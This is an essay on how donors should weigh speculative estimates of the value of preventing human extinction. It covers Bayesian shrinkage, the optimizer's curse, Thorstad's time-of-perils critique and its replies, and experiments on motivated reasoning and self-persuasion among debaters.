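*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* accepts Karnofsky's basic point and illustrates it with an imaginary charity that wants to invent "metawidgets". There is a 49.99% chance that metawidgets are worth nothing, a 50% chance that they are worth 1 and a 0.01% chance that they are worth 100. The possible value of 1 contributes 0.5 to the expected value, and the possible value of 100 contributes only 0.01. An analyst then reports that metawidgets are worth 100. He is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so he is four times as likely to report 100 when it is the true value as when it is not. His report raises the contribution from the possible value of 100 to about 0.04, and the total expected value from 0.51 to only about 0.54.

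But if the spectacular possibility were worth 100,000, with the same 0.01% chance, the same report would make it contribute about 40, far more than the modest one. The sceptical conclusion holds only if the prior probability of a return falls fast enough as the return grows. The reply argues that extinction prevention is a worse choice than ordinary charity only under priors so extreme that they almost rule out high returns, and that nothing in our experience justifies such priors. It also cites Yudkowsky's objection to Karnofsky's first example, where a prior of 0 and an estimate of 10 each have a standard deviation of 1. The two hardly overlap, so a sensible person would suspect that one of them was wrong instead of settling on 5.

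Another danger is counting the same doubt twice. An analyst who lowered her estimate because it seemed too good to be true has already applied a prior. If a donor with the same prior lowers it again, the final estimate will be too low.

The reply also gives a case in which high returns seem believable. Asteroids the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once every hundred million years, so the chance of one hitting in any century is about one in a million. A search programme costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact. On the reply's rough figures, the programme saved one living person and a ten-billionth of humanity's future for each $10,000 spent. Aid that saves a life for $1,000 would do no better if the whole future matters ten times as much as everyone now alive. The calculation favours the programme by treating finding a large asteroid as equivalent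 to stopping it, but its main input is the measured frequency of impacts.

Estimates for AI have no such input. The reply quotes Anna Salamon's estimate, from a conference talk, that each dollar of research saves the lives of eight people alive today. It then suggests treating extinction work as a bet in which either the estimate is right or the gift achieves nothing. If aid saves a life for $1,000, the research would do better as long as Salamon's estimate had more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

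Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, rejects a particular way of arguing for charities that try to avert extinction. A donor hears that a gift will save 10⁵⁰ lives. She has no idea how likely this is, but thinks it would be arrogant to assign a probability below one in a million, so she concludes that the gift saves at least 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. This reasoning takes her from confusion to certainty that the gift is overwhelmingly valuable. Karnofsky denies, however, that Bayesian adjustment rules out such charities, and says he has long considered the reduction of global catastrophic risks a promising cause.

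Reluctance to bet against something at a million to one doesn't show that it has at least a one-in-a-million chance. Karnofsky would hesitate to offer those odds against a flying spaghetti monster behind his head, simply because he could lose so much. And the probabilities of incompatible claims can't add up to more than one, so nobody can consistently give a one-in-a-million chance to each of ten million such claims.

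Karnofsky also says that critics have misread his prior. It describes how good an action would look to someone better informed, not how well it turns out. If a naive investor makes 100 investments, several may bring enormous gains even though every one was a bad bet. A few spectacular successes in the history of philanthropy are therefore consistent with a sceptical prior. The asteroid search is harder to dismiss, because people could see its value beforehand, but Karnofsky can accept the estimate of that value as well grounded. He and his critics disagree mainly about whether estimates for AI resemble the asteroid estimate or the mugger's promise.

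A remaining weakness in his answer is that he says the same broad conclusions hold for means as for medians, but doesn't work out a case. He uses medians because his heavy-tailed curves give unrealistically high means. The examples above show that means and medians can differ by a factor of ten or much more.

### Why the best-looking cause will probably disappoint

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if nobody has been careless or dishonest. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest case, three options are all worth 0, and the error in each estimate averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the expected disappointment rises to about 2,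 according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, with the highest estimate belonging to the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 98% of the time. The original paper had greatly understated the curse because a simulation error produced a figure of 0.22 instead of 0.54.

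When estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, Bayesian adjustment lowers the high ones without changing their order. When some are noisier than others, the adjustment can change which option to choose. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50 coins. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction. Five of them are above 50, and the highest is 60. All nine of these boxes contain 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest label yields five fewer coins than choosing the one with the exact label.

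Errors of this kind also affect estimates from good experiments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at the technology company Meta, where randomised trials help to decide which changes to launch. The trials often overstate the benefits of the changes selected for launch, especially when they are too small to measure an effect well. The researchers correct for this by pulling the results towards a prior based on other experiments. Donors to extinction prevention have no comparable set of past results on which to base a prior.

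The woman with $2,000 may never have compared dozens of possible catastrophes, but other people did, and she heard about the one they ranked highest. Even if every estimate was honest, she should expect the top one to be too high, especially if it was among the least certain. GiveWell also chose bed nets from many candidates, so the same bias applies to them. But malaria deaths can be observed, which leaves less room for error.

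### One long calculation or several rough views

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky turned his distrust of fragile estimates into a method for making decisions. In sequence thinking, a person puts everything into one model, makes a best guess at each part, and accepts the conclusion. In cluster thinking, they consider the decision from several perspectives and limit each one's influence according to how likely its conclusion is to hold up after further information and thought.

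His example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each. She cuts the vaccine estimate by 50% for weak evidence and by another 50% for possible incompetence. She cuts the space estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for possible incompetence, 80% because experts prefer the vaccines, and another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. This leaves the vaccine charity with a quarter of its original estimate and the space charity with 1/8,000. The space charity still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times as high, and a calculation about the far future can easily produce such a ratio.

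A cluster thinker may accept the same calculation and still choose the vaccines. She counts the space charity's higher estimate as one point in its favour, but the vaccine charity has a reliable estimate, a better organisation, expert support and a better record. She gives no more weight to an unreliable argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another than to an argument that it is ten times as good.

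Karnofsky argues that such estimates should be reduced because long calculations often go wrong through a single bad or missing number, usually making unusual plans look better than they are. He imagines a drunk person who finds a clever argument for jumping from a height. The person could try to adjust for being drunk, but he would be choosing the adjustment while drunk. It would be safer for him to set a firm limit on what he will do in response to any strange argument. Someone who fears that she is deceiving herself has a similar reason to want a limit, because she would choose any correction with the judgement she distrusts.

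Limiting how much weight any one argument can have has drawbacks. Karnofsky admits that cluster thinking can give "this charity seems better run" as much weight as "this charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", which is a terrible mistake if the large number is right. He also admits that he defines reliability loosely, which would let a complacent person dismiss any unwelcome argument as fragile. Ordinary opinion can also be badly wrong. He thinks most people defer to it too much, and that the world needs more sequence thinking because it produces new ideas and makes their assumptions easy to criticise. He once resisted some arguments about catastrophic risks because he took them for naive chains of logic, before he learned how much research lay behind them. He advises exploring with sequence thinking and usually making the final choice with cluster thinking, while working to make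 promising arguments more reliable.

### Estimates that are too low

Thin evidence also undermines reassurance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

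P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The last term is then one in a million, so the true risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

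A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and most errors never lead to a retraction. The theory behind an argument can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His calculation failed because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat inside the Earth.

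The main example is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it estimated.

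The collider's safety analysis did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years on the basis of this analysis, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so the collider seems to have been safe.

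The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar fear about black holes. As an illustration, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from it and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would therefore have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for putting it that low. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that colleagues resisted a similar point when he raised it in 2000. Even a 2 in 100,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth allows about 100,000 expected deaths.

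Better arguments can reduce the doubt. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that those that didn't would keep an electric charge that makes them easier to stop, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers still see. The collider would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed. Ord and colleagues also recommend that independent groups repeat the work, and that one team try to show that the danger is real while another assesses it neutrally.

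This reasoning seems to make every action suspect, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, and the possibilities cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper, concluding that even if it has only a 10% chance of being right, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in 10 million.

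Doubt about an argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, but it hardly changes intermediate ones. It might turn a 10% risk into 10.001%. A critic therefore needs an extraordinarily reliable argument to put the risk from AI at one in a billion, but not to put it at 5%.

People deciding whether to switch on a collider can avoid all of its risk by leaving it off, whereas a donor can change only part of a risk. If the danger is a thousand times as likely as she thought, the most any gift could prevent is also a thousand times larger. But doubt about the argument for how her $2,000 would help gives her no reason to raise her estimate of the good it would do, because if that argument is wrong, the money might do nothing or even add to the danger.

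## How much of the value of preventing extinction rests on disputed assumptions

Even if a donor knew that her gift lowered the chance of extinction this century, its value would depend on how long humanity could then expect to survive. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake only if humanity, having escaped extinction now, survives for about a billion years. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value and the moral importance of future people, but argues that most of the value of preventing extinction depends on this factual assumption.

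### Why a high risk does not make prevention more valuable

Thorstad begins with a model he takes from Ord. Every century of human life is worth the same amount, v. Humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the world is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, this comes to 4v. If r is 0.1%, it comes to 999v.

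Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survivors get this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of removing a given fraction of this century's extinction risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but the survivors can expect only five centuries, counting this one. If the risk is 2%, removing a tenth of it raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but the survivors can expect 50 centuries. The gain is 0.1v in both cases, where v is the value of one century, and removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

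Campaigners often cite frightening estimates, such as Ord's one in six, as a reason to give. In this model, a higher estimate doesn't change the value of a gift that removes a fixed share of the risk, and it lowers the value of a gift that removes a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when r is 20% and 0.5v when r is 2%.

A gain of 0.1v is still large, equivalent to a billion lives if ten billion people live in each century. The model also applies to the $10,000 gift that cuts this century's risk by 1 in 10 billion. With a constant risk of 20%, survivors can expect five centuries, or 50 billion lives, so the gift saves five lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 from the nets. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the gift saves a million.

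So the simple model puts extinction prevention slightly ahead on these figures, and Thorstad accepts that some of this work may be good value, but he denies that it is astronomically better than the alternatives. The size of the advantage matters to a donor who doubts her own estimates, because it takes far less doubt about whether the money works to cancel an advantage of two to one than an advantage of 400,000 to one.

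Thorstad tries several ways of raising the figure. One is to assume that later centuries are worth more than this one, because more people will live in them and live better. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% per century and we remove a tenth of this century's risk. If the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as the present one, the gain is 0.5v, where v is the value of the present century. If it is worth N² times as much, the gain is 4.5v, and if N³ times, 60.5v. With a risk of 0.2% per century, the same three gains are 50v, about 50,000v and about 75 million v, so growth makes the gain very large only when the risk is already low. Making every later century safer also helps little. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk from all centuries at once gains five-ninths of v, and removing nine-tenths gains 45v.

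### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is the assumption that supports astronomical estimates of the value of preventing extinction. Under this hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay that way. The astronomer Carl Sagan described such a period, in which a species acquires the power to destroy itself and either learns to control that power or dies.

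Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 100,000 in every century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk again raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. But survivors can now expect 100,000 centuries instead of five, so the gain is 0.02 × 100,000v, or 2,000v, compared with 0.1v before.

People who face a 20% risk of extinction in every century are unlikely to survive many centuries, so the danger has to pass quickly for reducing this century's risk to have great value. The table applies Thorstad's formula to dangerous periods of different lengths. Each entry is the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk.

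| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk 1 in 100 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 | Later risk 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 200v | 2,000v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 160v | 1,600v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 27v | 269v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 3v | 29v |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

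Sagan and Ord hope that risk will fall sharply because humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this explanation lacking in detail, and uses greater unity between nations as a test. A world government would have only twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and two countries already have more than 15% each. But the worked case requires risk to fall by a factor of 20,000.

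Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic argument for the hypothesis. As societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad ranks this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. His main complaint is that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who think the risk is high mostly blame technology, and even technology meant for safety can be dangerous. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also be used to direct one towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, though people who think the risk is high complain that the world badly neglects extinction.

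Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but an engineered plague or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars. Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, a tiny part of his 1 in 6 estimate for total existential risk.

Thorstad calls the three arguments "inconclusive". He sets aside a fourth, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage every other risk. He reasonably says the questions are too hard to settle in one paper, but this leaves out what may be the most important argument for the many donors who worry mainly about AI.

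### Other dangers and smaller populations

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reworks several published estimates. In one of them, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider an imaginary $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe. They assume that, without such a catastrophe, the world's population would stay at ten billion for another million years. Under one of their three estimates of how often such catastrophes happen, the programme costs between $18 and $50 per year of life saved.

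People saved from a plague can still die in some other catastrophe. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises again, to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with his figure of about $100 for the best global health programmes. With a total risk of 1% per century instead of 20%, the $35,000 to $100,000 range would fall to between $1,800 and $5,000. The programme therefore looks much worse to someone who thinks the world is more dangerous.

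Thorstad also objects to Bostrom's use of cumulative risk, the chance that extinction happens at some point over a very long period. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, its extinction risk per century must stay below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. Thorstad lists this as a separate mistake, but it is largely the time of perils assumption again, because Bostrom's calculation works only if later generations are almost perfectly safe.

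The correction for population is more independent. It replaces the number of people the Earth or the galaxy could support, which Bostrom and others estimate, with the number demographers think are likely to be born. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 and the population keeps shrinking. Even without a catastrophe, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. The $10,000 gift does more good than the nets only if the future holds over 25 billion people, so on this projection the two do about the same amount of good.

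Even if humanity settles space, the value of preventing extinction depends on how high the risk is and how fast settlement spreads. In Tarsney's model, humanity spreads outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on extinction prevention does more good than spending on health as long as the risk of extinction stays below about 1.34% per century. If each colony instead takes a thousand years to fill up before its people move on to the next star, as Thorstad supposes, the risk has to stay below about 0.145% per century.

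Nobody can know birth rates thousands of years ahead, and Thorstad treats the projection as uncertain. He adds that populations of digital minds might grow much faster than human ones. A donor who gave a 1% chance to ten billion people living in every century for a million years would add a trillion lives to her expected total, forty times the number at which the gift is expected to do more good than the nets. Thorstad and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued in 2025 about whether she may do that.

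### Whether a 1% credence is enough

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be. Suppose a donor gives a credence of 1% to the worked version of the time of perils, and 99% to a risk that stays at 20% for ever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then has an expected value of

0.01 × 2,000v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 20.1v.

The hypothesis she thinks almost certainly false supplies about 200 times as much of this value as constant risk, the hypothesis she believes. Constant risk would supply most of the value only if her credence in the other hypothesis fell below about 1 in 20,000.

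Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) argues that it is a mistake to pick the most likely model of the future and calculate the stakes from it alone. Chappell takes an argument that Ord and colleagues made about tiny estimates of risk and extends it to estimates of value. He quotes Thorstad as writing that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the stakes are low, because a hypothesis that is probably false can still account for most of the expected value. To bring the expected stakes down, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely.

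Chappell allows two exceptions. An equally large possible harm could cancel out the possible gain, and a person may sincerely give a claim a vanishingly small credence. He dismisses Pascal's mugger on the second ground.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes the argument much further. He gives Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives a 0.01% chance of being right and concludes that reducing extinction risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would create an expected 10²⁸ lives. He says Thorstad's objections might make this reduction a hundred times less valuable, but that it would still be far better than the alternatives.

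### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad answered both in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He uses the term for what someone does when, told that a claim is implausible and poorly supported, they offer no new evidence but reply that it deserves at least some modest probability, which is enough for the argument to work.

Thorstad compares this with Pascal's wager, which says that any chance of an infinite reward from God is reason enough to believe. The many-gods objection is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers, or one who rewards only unbelievers. Naming more gods than the other side doesn't settle the matter. Thorstad calls this the naming game, and he gives two examples of it about the far future. In his "time of carols", everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. In his "time of Carol",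 a dictator of that name tortures all living things for a very long time. To dismiss these futures, we have to argue that they are implausible, and he thinks the time of perils likewise needs an argument that it is plausible.

In a comment under the post, Chappell replied that he had already made an exception for harms that cancel the gains, and that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. He is surely right about the carols. The dictator is harder to dismiss, because a civilisation that had become almost impossible to destroy might also be almost impossible to free. The figure of 2,000v assumes that every later century is good. If the safe centuries were as likely to be bad as good, and to the same degree, their expected value would be zero however long they lasted.

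Thorstad also argues that very low probabilities are normal. There are countless detailed claims one could make about the far future, and since they can't all be true together, most of them must be extremely improbable. He would put the time of carols below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The time of perils sounds more modest, but the versions that support enormous values combine several claims:

- extinction risk is startlingly high this century, perhaps 10% to 20%;
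- it will drop dramatically within a few centuries;
- it will fall to perhaps a ten-thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of its present level;
- it will stay there, without exception, for a million or a billion years.

He doesn't think it obvious that the combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%, or even near 1 in 10¹⁵.

This is a good reason not to treat 1% as the lowest probability a reasonable person may choose. It doesn't establish a particular lower number, because the probability of a claim depends on how specific it is. "Risk will eventually be much lower" covers many possible futures, while a risk of exactly 20% in every century forever is as specific as anything on Thorstad's list. Someone who rejects the time of perils for being too detailed should be just as suspicious of the simple model of constant risk.

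His last argument is that the effect of these doubts compounds. A donor who gives a claim a 1% chance keeps only a hundredth of the value that depends on it. In the worked case, assuming a time of perils makes prevention 20,000 times as valuable, raising its value from 0.1v in the simple model to 2,000v. If she gives that assumption a 1% chance, the 2,000v becomes 20v. If she also gives only 1% to the view that huge numbers of future people should count in full, it becomes 0.2v, and a third such concession leaves 0.002v, far below the simple model's 0.1v. Repeated concessions can also push the combined probability below the thresholds at which some philosophers would ignore it altogether.

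Multiplying the probabilities can overstate the loss. It is correct only if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier claims are true, and the claims may support one another. For example, a civilisation that has made itself very safe is also more likely to have a large population. Bentham's Bulldog also starts from a number many orders of magnitude larger than the one in the worked case, but the difference comes from Bostrom's largest population figure, which has the least evidence behind it.

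### Who has to justify a credence

Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He had offered the 1% as an illustration for readers who already find the time of perils somewhat credible, not to persuade those who think its probability negligible. He is right that the paper he was criticising called the case for the hypothesis inconclusive but did not argue that its probability was negligible. Calling an argument inconclusive leaves open every credence from one in a million to one in three, and in the worked case the two ends of that range lead to opposite conclusions. Thorstad is also right that an illustration gives a doubtful reader no reason to adopt the number.

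A commenter on the exchange thought the disagreement must be about whether the hypothesis deserves a very low credence, and said he would probably side with Chappell if "very low" meant less than about 1 in 10,000. In the worked case, a credence of 1 in 10,000 adds 0.2v to the 0.1v from constant risk. The unlikely hypothesis then supplies most of the value, as Chappell says it can, but the total of 0.3v is only three times what the simple model gave, which is not astronomical.

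People can call an opponent's number overconfident to avoid arguing for one of their own. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought a widely used figure for extinction risk, 0.1% a year, was at least ten times too high.

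A commenter on Chappell's post showed how easily either side can be accused of overconfidence. Suppose one person gives the time of perils a 10% chance and another gives it 1 in 10²⁰. The second person seems absurdly confident. But if they are asked how likely extinction is in the 50th century, assuming humanity survives that long, the doubter can say 1 in 1,000, while the believer has to give a minuscule figure and sounds just as overconfident.

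The commenter later withdrew the objection. Surviving N centuries is evidence that the risk per century is below about 1 in N, and if the risk falls at that rate, the expected length of the future has no upper limit. The reply is correct, but the expected length grows extremely slowly as more centuries are counted. If we survive this century and then face a risk of 1 in N in the Nth century from now, the expected length over Bostrom's ten million centuries is only about 17 centuries. If the risk in every later century is half that, the expected length is about 7,000 centuries. Both assumptions sound moderate, and no evidence we could collect in a lifetime would distinguish them.

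Thorstad wants the person who makes the strong claim to argue for it directly. That is a fair rule for a debate, but a donor still has to decide what to do with $2,000 in the meantime, and a credence of zero is also a strong claim. She can at least consider the parts of the hypothesis separately. The worked case assumes that present risk is high, which leaves three parts: that the risk will fall soon, that it will fall far enough, and that it will stay low. If she gives each a 1 in 20 chance, assuming the ones before it are true, her credence in the whole hypothesis is 1 in 8,000, and the time of perils supplies most of the value of her gift. If she gives each a 1 in 30 chance, her credence is 1 in 27,000, which is too low for the time of perils to supply most of the value. Few people could explain why they chose 1 in 20 over 1 in 30, and she also has to ask whether she chose it because she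 preferred the result.

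## What experiments show about self-deception

Psychologists and economists test whether wishes influence beliefs by giving people a reason to prefer one answer and measuring whether their beliefs move towards it. They usually do, but rarely all the way to the preferred answer.

### How a wish gets into a belief

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. On this account, their wish influences which memories and rules of inference come to mind while they build the case. They don't notice this influence, so the case seems objective to them, even if they know enough to have made an equally good one for the opposite conclusion.

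In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked them for memories from their own lives. Those who thought introversion was desirable recalled more introverted memories. People's views of their own personalities also shifted, but only within limits. Extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to think was desirable.

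Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith found a similar limit to self-deception in 1959. People did a boring task and then accepted a dollar to tell someone else that it was fun and exciting. Afterwards they rated it at 1.35 on a scale from -5 to 5, compared with -0.45 for people who had not praised it. They had talked themselves out of mild boredom, but they still rated the task far less favorably than they had described it.

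Wishes can influence beliefs more when the question is vague. People are more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings, such as sensitivity, and less inclined once researchers give them a specific definition. Speculative causes leave a lot of room for this influence. If the woman wanted to believe that bed nets don't prevent malaria, the clinic records would make that hard. Very little would stop her from believing that the risk of extinction from AI is 10% rather than 1% if she wanted it to be, or that it is 0.01% if she wanted that instead.

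### Which mistake a person fears

Mele's point that people guard against whichever mistake they fear more comes from the error-cost model of the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. In this model, high stakes distort judgement when one mistake seems far worse than the other, but not when both are equally bad. Kunda reviews experiments in which researchers raised the stakes of any error, for example by telling people they would have to justify their judgements to others. These people relied less on ethnic stereotypes, and their probability estimates depended less on the number they started from.

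Decision Science News, in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, describes an experiment in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants for whom green would have been good news waited longer before they accepted the result. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this pattern as people asking whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one.

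A more innocent explanation is that a person who feels well has some reason to doubt a test that says she is ill, so waiting longer might be sensible. Kunda notes that critics in the 1970s made this objection to the whole field. They argued that people reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed, not because they wanted them to be true. The best answer is an experiment that assigns people a motive at random, so that their earlier beliefs can't account for the result.

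Many people also don't regard this kind of bias as a fault. In three experiments about everyday situations, participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing something the evidence didn't support, and they asked for less evidence when a belief would do good than when it might do harm. This leniency seems likely to extend to the belief that one can help to save humanity and to the belief that children need the money more.

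The error-cost model doesn't specify which mistake a given person fears. The woman may fear ignoring a real danger, like the owner who keeps his ship in port, or she may fear giving up a profession for nothing and looking foolish to her family. Because the model fits either bias, it is better at explaining her bias afterwards than at predicting it.

### Debaters who came to believe the side they drew

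Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele summarise their laboratory experiment on self-deception in *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), on the blog Imperfect Cognitions. People took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done, which gave them a reason to report what they really believed. Some, chosen at random, knew that they could soon earn money by persuading others that they had done well. They were about six percentage points more confident than the rest. Confidence also made people more persuasive, so they stood to gain from fooling themselves.

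*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, among 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers draw lots to decide who argues for and against a motion, and debaters have 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement helpful to one side was true, and the probability that teams on one side would win most of the debates in other rooms. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

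| Gap between the two sides | After preparing | After an hour's debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in statements that help one side | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Belief that one side will win in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps |

At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two groups had the same factual beliefs. Fifteen minutes of preparation therefore opened a gap of about seven points on questions of fact, even though accurate answers earned money. The early gap in donations was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the rise in the second row appears only because the online tournaments alone repeated that question after the debate, and their gap was already 6.9 points before it.

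The debaters may not have been thinking wishfully. The researchers found that part of the effect came from preparing more arguments for one's own side and not allowing for the imbalance. The distinction matters to psychologists, but either cause could mislead the woman with $2,000. If she mostly reads and repeats arguments for extinction prevention, she could be misled this way without wishing the danger were real.

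The effect is modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation for each of the first two measures, according to Schwardmann and colleagues. Across all three measures, it averages only 21% of the typical effect in earlier laboratory studies. The earlier effects may have been larger because journals preferred striking results or because the studies used unusually divisive topics. When other researchers repeated one of those laboratory studies exactly, the effect was about half its original size.

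Even a modest shift can matter when a decision depends on several uncertain numbers. If each side moved half of the seven points, a neutral person's 50% would become about 53.6%, which multiplies the odds by 1.15. Suppose arguing for extinction prevention multiplied the woman's odds on each of the three parts of the time of perils hypothesis by the same amount, and that she would otherwise have given each part a 1 in 30 chance. Each part would rise to about 1 in 26, and her credence in the whole hypothesis would rise from 1 in 27,000 to about 1 in 18,000. Above 1 in 20,000, the hypothesis supplies most of the value of her gift. Nobody has tested whether self-persuasion works the same way on such small probabilities.

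The gap in factual beliefs was less than half as large among debaters with more than the median years of experience as among the others, but the more experienced debaters were just as biased about which side would win in other debates. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on the gap or the bias.

The adjudicators, themselves experienced members of the debating world, expected these results. On average, they predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs at the online tournaments, and the actual gap was 7.8. For confidence, they predicted 7.7 points, and the actual gap was 7.2. Debaters thus show the bias even though their community knows about it, which suggests that learning about self-persuasion doesn't eliminate it. Emily Pronin and her colleagues called the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself the "bias blind spot". The adjudicators'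 forecasts don't prove that debaters have this blind spot, because the researchers didn't ask debaters to predict their own bias.

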